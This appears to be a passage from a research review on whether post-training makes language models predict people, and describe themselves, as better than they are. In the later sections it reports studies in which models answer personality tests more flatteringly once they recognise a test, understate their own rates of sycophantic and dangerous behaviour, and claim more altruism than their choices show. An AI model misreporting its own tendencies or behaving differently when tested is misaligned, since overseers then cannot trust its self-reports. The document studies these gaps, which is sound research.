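Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found no such reversal in a much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people that extends the Psych-101 dataset used to train Centaur. They measured the probability that each model gave to people's actual responses.

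Base models did better in almost every direct comparison, and post-training lowered the average score in every area of psychology. The study measured the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, both below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

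The data include the repeated matrix games and the collection of one-shot games in which Shapira and colleagues found the opposite. The results may still be compatible. Binz and colleagues gave each model the transcript of a participant's whole session, so although each game was one-shot for the participant, the model could use that person's earlier games to predict the next one. If base models are better at picking up a person's habits, they would predict better than post-trained models in this setup and worse when given each game alone. The studies also used different scores, and Binz and colleagues report averages by area of psychology instead of a separate result for these games.

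Binz and colleagues used a score that heavily penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which could lower their score even if their top answer was the most common human response. So the researchers also counted how often each model's top answer matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

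The gap has grown over time. For instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, while the base models kept improving. The loss was largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language. The loss in reasoning is to be expected if training for correct answers removes human mistakes, but the loss in language has no obvious connection with rationality or kindness.

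Further training does not always make a model less like people. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, improved by an average of 0.28 on Psych-201 tasks outside its training set. This result is more encouraging than its results on card sorting and evidence gathering, though the average may include failures on individual tasks.

### How rewarding approved answers could change a forecast

Shapira and colleagues attribute the normative bias to the way preference training works. Developers want answers that earn a high reward, but they also want to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. A common method therefore maximizes the average reward minus a penalty:

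Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

Here π₀(x) is the original probability of answer x, π(x) is its new probability and r(x) is its reward. The second sum measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum a small change in any of them must have the same effect on the total. This gives

r(x) − β log[π(x) / π₀(x)] − β = constant

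Solving for π(x) gives the formula that Shapira and colleagues use:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With two answers, the odds of the first against the second change by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a base model gives "accept" a 60% chance, so the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the reward for "accept" is 1 unit higher than for "reject" and β is 0.5, the new odds are 1.5 × e², or about 11, and the probability of acceptance rises to 92%. If β were 2, which weakens the push toward the reward, it would rise only to 71%.

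If the 60% estimate was accurate, the new forecast overestimates how often people accept. Bluffing and retaliation could become rare in a model's forecasts in the same way, because raters would not approve of them, even if the model retained the information that people do such things.

#### What a constant push cannot explain

The same formula shows why the correlations need a more complicated explanation. To see this, we can apply the push from the example to each of four invented decisions for which a base model's forecasts are exactly right.

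| Decision | People who accept, and base forecast | Forecast after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 65% |
| 2 | 40% | 83% |
| 3 | 60% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% |

The average forecast is now 34 points too high, but the correlation between the forecasts and people's choices is still 0.96. Always giving acceptance the same extra reward keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't explain why Llama 3 70B's correlation went from 0.35 to −0.36.

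The formula can explain that result only if the extra reward for accepting is larger in decisions where people tend to refuse. That is possible, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure rewards. The explanation also assumes that raters' approval of agreeable answers carries over to the word "accept" in a game transcript, although raters judge an assistant's answers to users and have probably seen few moves in bargaining games.

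The formula also describes the ideal end point of one kind of training. In practice, that training may stop well short of this point. The training also usually follows a stage in which the model imitates sample answers, and the formula does not apply to that stage.

### Rational, kind or simply inaccurate

The study's title says that post-training makes models normative, but the main result doesn't show this, because correlation ignores the direction of an error. Shapira and colleagues did measure closeness to a norm in the one-shot games, where the forecasts of post-trained models correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. This supports a shift toward game theory's idea of rational play. But the researchers introduce the bias as a preference for cooperative, fair and socially appropriate behavior. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium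 is mutual defection, so a model whose forecasts move toward it expects people to cooperate less.

The study therefore does not explain why GPT-4 overestimated giving in the dictator game, where the equilibrium is to give nothing. Preference training may still have caused that error, but showing this would require measuring the direction of models' errors in games where kindness and self-interest lead to different choices.

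Forecasts of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could show whether post-trained models predict people to be too self-interested or too generous, but Shapira and colleagues report only the correlations. Bargaining forecasts would be less useful. In the final round, a player who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and so does a very agreeable one, so predictions of far too much acceptance would fit either explanation.

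The results with extra instructions are only slightly more informative. Base models won 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player and 98 to 4 when it described one who values fairness. The selfish description might have helped post-trained models catch up if their only fault were expecting too much kindness, but both models in each pair received it, and the win counts don't show whether either one improved.

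The human players also faced machine opponents. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, they played against language models with names such as Alice, without knowing that these were models. In the matrix games, 195 people played against strategies prepared with GPT-4, after being told that the opponent might be a person or a machine. People may learn to play differently against an opponent that writes and bargains like an assistant, so the base models' advantage might be larger or smaller in games between two people.

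### Knowing a distribution without sampling from it

Some post-trained models perform badly because they can describe a distribution but can't reproduce it when they answer one question at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o a target such as 70% A and 30% B and asked it for one answer at a time. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for the whole distribution at once, it gave 70% and 30%.

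That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o only needed to repeat percentages stated in the prompt. But GPT-4o also did badly when the prompt gave no percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

A test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more relevant, since the prompt did not contain the answers. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of responses that would have to change to match the real distribution. When they had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, the combined answers had an error of 0.46. When they instead asked it in a single request to describe how the population would respond, its estimate had an error of 0.22.

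The 120 pairs are weaker evidence of what the models know because Shapira and colleagues used next-token probabilities, which post-training distorts in these tests. They did not ask the post-trained models what percentage of people would accept an offer. Asking this might recover some of the lost accuracy, although base models often have trouble answering such a question in a usable form.

Opinion surveys are a clear case where models' predictions are distorted but not idealized. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B predict how 22 groups of Americans would answer survey questions. The table shows how far their predictions were from the real answers, so lower is better.

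| Forecast | Familiar survey series | Different survey series |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model after training on survey results | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model after training on survey results | 0.109 | 0.148 |

The base model was barely better than assigning every answer equal probability, and the chat model was far worse. Suh and colleagues found that the chat model put too much probability on one option letter, such as A, which is an error unrelated to how people ought to behave.

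Training on other survey results removed most of the difference between the two versions, so the chat model had apparently kept most of the information needed for accurate predictions, or could easily relearn it. This is a single pair of models from 2023, but it shows that a large loss of accuracy after post-training can come from the form of the answer.

### Simulating people with base models

If post-training makes models less like people, researchers could simulate people with base models instead. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, so a long enough description of a person should make it write like that particular kind of person. Post-training replaces this variety with the voice of a single helpful assistant.

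They support the argument with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model predicts each token as well as if it were guessing among 8 equally likely ones. On Reddit posts, perplexity was typically 50% to 100% higher for post-trained models than for their base versions.

Moon and colleagues also argue that post-training weakens or removes negative human traits in particular. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Such an effect would directly cause models to idealize people, and they cite earlier work in which post-trained models invented people whose life stories contained few hardships or failures. Perplexity alone can't show the effect, because a model could assign high perplexity to Reddit posts for their slang or spelling without idealizing the people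 who wrote them.

In their own experiment, base models first answered interview questions about an invented life. The researchers then matched each invented person to a real participant with similar demographics and had the model play dictator and trust games as that person. They wanted to reproduce how much more Americans give to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other.

| Extra money for own party, dictator game | Democrats | Republicans |
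|---|---|---|
| People, study published in 2015 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with life stories | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with demographic answers only | 1.66 | 0.26 |
| People, study published in 2021 | 2.46 | 2.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with life stories | 2.58 | 1.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with demographic answers only | 2.14 | 1.60 |

The life stories brought the model closer to people in both studies. The prompts also stated the year of the original experiment, because partisan hostility had grown over time. But the table shows only differences in giving, so it would not reveal equal overestimates for both parties. The experiment compared ways of prompting, not base models with post-trained ones, so the case for base models still depends on perplexity and earlier studies.

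Binz and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding participants' age, nationality, education and similar facts to the prompt. The effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and post-trained models. These descriptions of participants were much shorter than the life stories, and reproducing a group difference is easier than predicting one person's next choice.

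Base models are also difficult to use. Moon and colleagues had to use a post-trained model to filter out output that wasn't dialogue, such as computer code. When Shapira and colleagues ended the prompt with a plain "Answer:" instead of a structured line, base models assigned less than 10% of the probability to the permitted answers.

### Separating preference training from the other stages

These comparisons cannot show that preference training in particular is responsible, because the 120 pairs cover only the start and end of post-training. Post-training also includes imitating sample answers and often practice on problems with checkable solutions.

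Jang and colleagues came closer by testing OLMo 2, whose developers released the model after every stage of training. The researchers measured how far the model's answers were from the distribution it was supposed to sample.

| Stage of training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitating sample answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After practice on checkable problems | 0.442 |

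Preference training added 0.090 to the error, about as much as the imitation stage before it. But each stage builds on the previous one, so preference training might have had a different effect if it had come first. Training on more ordinary text did not increase the error. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on a large amount of additional code had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-trained version.

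The damage may not require preference training. According to public descriptions, the developers of Mistral 7B v0.3 trained it to imitate sample answers but did not use human preferences. Its sampling error still rose from 0.20 to 0.45, and in the comparison of 120 pairs, its correlation with people in bargaining fell from 0.43 to 0.09. If the descriptions are accurate, the reward formula can't explain that fall. Sample answers written by or for a polite assistant could create a similar bias, or training could have made the model put too much probability on one answer.

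Two other studies compare models across training stages, but they address slightly different questions. Ge and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training on choices between gambles. They suggest that the imitation stage may be the main source of the difference between its reasoning and conversational versions, but the models were making their own choices, not predicting people's. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what models consider right, what they predict people will do and what they would do themselves when someone has committed a crime. Some post-trained versions of OLMo made decisions that matched their predictions of people less closely, but the effect varied with the type of training and the size of the model. The comparison left out base models because they do not follow the instructions reliably enough.

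The released OLMo models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could ask the versions from just before and just after preference training what percentage of people give nothing, half or everything in the dictator game. Both versions can follow instructions, so a higher signed error in the later version would be evidence that preference training makes a model predict more generosity.

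## What the error predicts about models' descriptions of themselves

People also ask language models about themselves, for example whether they would lie under pressure or share a sum of money. If models idealize people, they may idealize themselves for the same reason. The argument has three steps:

1. When a model describes what it would do, it is partly forecasting how an agent will act.
2. A model's forecasts of agents lean toward how they ought to act.
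3. Its forecast of itself should therefore lean the same way.

The first step is the weak one, because a model may not need to predict anything to answer a question about itself. Post-training rewards answers in which the assistant is honest and considerate, and some of those answers describe the assistant. A model could learn from them to call itself generous, much as it learns to state its name, without using what it has learned about people. It might then idealize both people and itself, but for unrelated reasons.

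### Four quantities for one task

To test the argument, researchers need four measurements of the same task. In the dictator game they are:

- H, the share of the money that people give
- P, the share that the model predicts people will give
- B, the share that the model gives when it plays
- S, the share that the model says it would give

The model idealizes people by P − H and itself by S − B. Here are two invented models:

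| | H | P | P − H | B | S | S − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 42% | +12 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 42% | +12 | 20% | 50% | +30 |

Both models describe themselves as much more generous than people are. Model 1's description is accurate, but Model 2 actually gives less than people do. Comparing only S with H would not reveal this difference.

A model's flattering description of itself can be accurate, because post-training may have made the model generous. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recounts that Mei and colleagues found models more altruistic than the median human in games such as the dictator game. But models differ in how generous they are. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), people and models could swap bundles of goods with someone else. When a swap that left neither side worse off was possible, people chose one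 less than half the time, while every model did so over 80% of the time. But Phi-4 and two Gemini 2.5 models were also significantly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

A model's behavior also depends on the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave 49.1% in the dictator game when the prompt assigned it a generous persona and 22.1% when it assigned a selfish one. These figures are close to those of the two invented models, so S and B can be compared only if the model answers and plays under the same persona.

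### What a shared cause would predict

If a single tendency toward the ideal causes both errors, the errors should rise together. Models that overestimate people's generosity the most should also overestimate their own the most, and tasks that produce a large error about people should also produce a large error about the model. If the errors have separate causes, the size of one should not help predict the size of the other.

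Two complications could mislead a researcher who looked only at the correlation. The first is that a model might base its forecast of people on its own behavior. If it gives 50%, says so, and assumes that people do the same, then P − H is +20 and S − B is zero. The model idealizes people because it is generous itself, but it describes itself correctly. This is a real possibility, because GPT-4o's forecasts of people's gambles were very similar to its own choices.

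Conversely, a model might tend to give high numbers. It would then overestimate both people's gifts and its own, and the two overestimates would rise together even if the model had no tendency toward the ideal. Researchers could check for this with questions where the ideal answer is a low number, such as how often someone lies.

### Self-ratings and choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) came close to measuring S − B for altruism. Andric had 24 models rate themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements and make 17 choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. The average self-rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to (5.65 − 1) / 6, or 77.5%. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, so the average gap was about 12 points.

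| Model | Self-rating | Altruistic choices | Gap (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 56% | +33 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79% | 48% | +31 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 85% | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% | −17 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resembles the first invented model, with a flattering description that its choices supported. Grok 4 Fast is more like the second.

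The size of the average gap means little, however, because a self-rating of 77.5% is not a prediction of choosing the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. The gap amounts to about two of the 17 choices, so a slightly different set of choices could have removed it. One choice was whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting may be the better advice. The models also weren't choosing for themselves, because Andric's prompt told them that they were advising a friend, to discourage evasive answers.

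The correlation between self-ratings and choices, which avoids the conversion problem, was 0.36 across the 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Models that rate themselves as more altruistic may make somewhat more altruistic choices, but the sample is too small to be sure.

#### Answers that depend on the test

A model's description of itself can also change while the model stays the same. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave older models a 100-item personality test and varied the number of questions in each prompt. When each prompt contained 20 questions instead of one, GPT-4's average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved in the socially desirable direction by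 an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

GPT-4 probably answered differently because more questions made the test easier to recognize. Given five questions, it could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey also made its answers more desirable, even when it saw only one question. Rewording the questions in the negative roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements explains at most part of it.

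Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to reduce this effect by having nine models choose between two equally desirable statements at a time. They compared the models' answers when told to be honest with their answers when told to make the best possible impression. The difference was large on an ordinary rating scale and much smaller with the paired statements. But the models answered as 50 invented people, and the method measures how far an instruction can shift their answers, not how flattering the honest answers were.

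The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices can also depend on whether the model is allowed to answer neutrally. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated values matched their forced choices much better when the models could answer neutrally about their values. When they could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

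### Whether self-reports track behavior at all

Several larger studies test whether models that score higher on a self-report also show more of the corresponding behavior. This correlation can't show whether models describe themselves too favorably, because it would be the same if every model overestimated itself by the same amount.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). In people, certain traits are associated with certain behavior. People with more self-control, for example, tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the corresponding associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

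When a prompt told the models to be agreeable, their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply but their sycophancy hardly changed. This is better evidence that models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behavior, because the researchers changed the descriptions and observed the behavior. The associations between self-reports and behavior are harder to interpret. To score each model separately, Han and colleagues compared its answers across different prompts, temperature settings and repeated runs. If a model has a stable personality, most of that variation is noise, and its self-reports will predict little even if they are correct on average.

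Personality tests designed for humans may also ask about the wrong traits for models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 statements about behavior typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models grouped into five traits. Contreras then had the models respond to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses.

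| Trait | Correlation between self-report and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |

None of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and the average is 0.09. Three other language models rated the same behavior and agreed with the people fairly well, at 0.51 on average, so noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the low correlations. The result for guardedness is the most informative because people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

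For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models. A shared idea of a good assistant may influence both the models' self-reports and their ratings of one another. However, the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits.

Models' advice can also contradict their self-descriptions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models for a recommendation. Models frequently endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Ten people also chose the option they thought was better in each dilemma, so the models' answers can be compared with human ones. But the study doesn't measure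 P, because it didn't ask the models to predict the human answers.

### A picture of AI assistants

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the weak step. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, on nine existing evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. The predictions and the behavior are in the same units, so S − B has a clear meaning here.

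They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behavior. The table shows the average correlation between each set of answers and the model's actual behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
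| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and other models' answers did at least as well. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and little knowledge of their own particular tendencies. This supports part of the argument's first step, since models seem to draw on predictions about some kind of agent when they describe themselves. But that agent is an AI assistant, and the study includes no predictions about people.

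The models did idealize themselves. With only a description to go on, their predictions were 19 percentage points below their actual rates on average, and 42 points below on a benchmark of dangerous behavior under pressure. (The gap is negative because most of the evaluations count harmful acts, so a lower number is more flattering.)

Much of this flattery appeared only when the question was about the model itself. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the predictions by 15 points, or by 9 when the model was given the exact questions. It raised them on a test of ability, where a high rate is good. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If the result holds, it counts against the simplest version of the argument, because a model that overrates agents in general should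 be about equally wrong whether the question says "you" or "AI agents".

An attempt to train self-knowledge supports the alternative that models learn a self-description directly. After training on records of their own behavior, four models predicted that behavior better, but only for the kind of question they had practiced. The training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their behavior before training.

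#### The ideal assistant

The ideal for an assistant may also differ from the ideal for a person. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, gave four models every pair from a set of 32 qualities and asked which of the two a future update should improve. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons and caring about the people the model works with won 80%. Pride came last, at 10%, and independence from other people's judgments also ranked low.

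Again, the models chose somewhat differently when the update was for another AI assistant rather than for themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, chose pride in 37% of comparisons for another assistant and 18% for itself. These are only stated preferences, and for two of the four models, nearly half of the clear preferences reversed when the options swapped places. Still, if models idealize themselves, the ideal may be a modest and obliging assistant, which is not how most people would describe an ideal person.

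Post-training may not be the only reason models describe themselves differently from other people. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cites research in which base models already endorsed statements of distress more readily for a simulated person than for themselves. It also counts ten pairs of phrases in training data, each with a first-person version and a version about someone else. The first-person version was typically about six times as common in the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, but only one and a half times as common in preference-training data. Models therefore learn about "I" and about other people from a different mix of text at each stage.

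### Predicting people and oneself in the same test

Two studies asked the same models about both people and themselves. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. The models predicted that people would report the crime in about half of the cases but said that they themselves would report it in over 90%.

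In one case, a witness saw their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini judged that reporting the friend was right, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing it. These models evidently did not answer the question about themselves by forecasting what a typical person would do.

The result doesn't rule out a shared cause, because the study has no value for H. A forecast of 50% idealizes people by 20 points if they actually report 30% of such crimes, but is too cynical if they report 70%. Four annotators judged whether someone should report the crime in 80 of the cases, but their judgments don't show how often people do. The study also has no value for B, since no model had an opportunity to report anyone.

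In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the number-guessing game, in which players guess lower when they expect their opponents to reason further. He told the models that they were playing against humans, against other AI models, or against "AI models like you". Kim calls 21 of the models self-aware because they guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either group of AIs. He concludes that these models consider themselves the most rational, followed by other AIs and then humans.

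In a large group, 20 is the best guess if the others average 30. People averaged about 37 in Nagel's experiments, so the models idealized them slightly. If all 28 models in Kim's data had played one another, using the guesses they made against AIs, the average would have been 8.6 and the winning number about 5.7. The models therefore correctly predicted that AIs play closer to the equilibrium than people do. But the 12 models that typically guessed 0 overestimated the other AIs, one of which, GPT-3.5, typically guessed 50.

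The evidence that the models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. Only 8 of the 21 models had a lower median guess against models like themselves, and the average difference was 1.15. Such a difference could also be justified, since an advanced model's copies would reason further than GPT-3.5.

In any case, the game can't measure S − B, because a model's guess could never show that it overrates its own rationality. Suppose a model plays many copies of itself and they all guess 10. A guess of 10 makes sense only if the others average 15, so the model appears to expect its copies to play less rationally than they do. The same is true for every guess above 0, and at 0 the expectation is exactly right.

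None of these studies measures both gaps in the same models, so the link between idealizing people and idealizing oneself is untested. Two findings weakly suggest that one gap can shrink without the other. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best recent models forecast people's choices in economic games much more accurately than weaker ones did, whereas Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-prediction between small models and the most advanced ones. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures.

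The dictator game would allow a proper test, since human results exist for dozens of versions. Researchers could ask each model how much people give and how much it would give, then have it divide the money in a separate conversation. With enough models and versions of the game, they could see whether P − H, the model's overestimate of people's giving, rises with S − B, its overestimate of its own.
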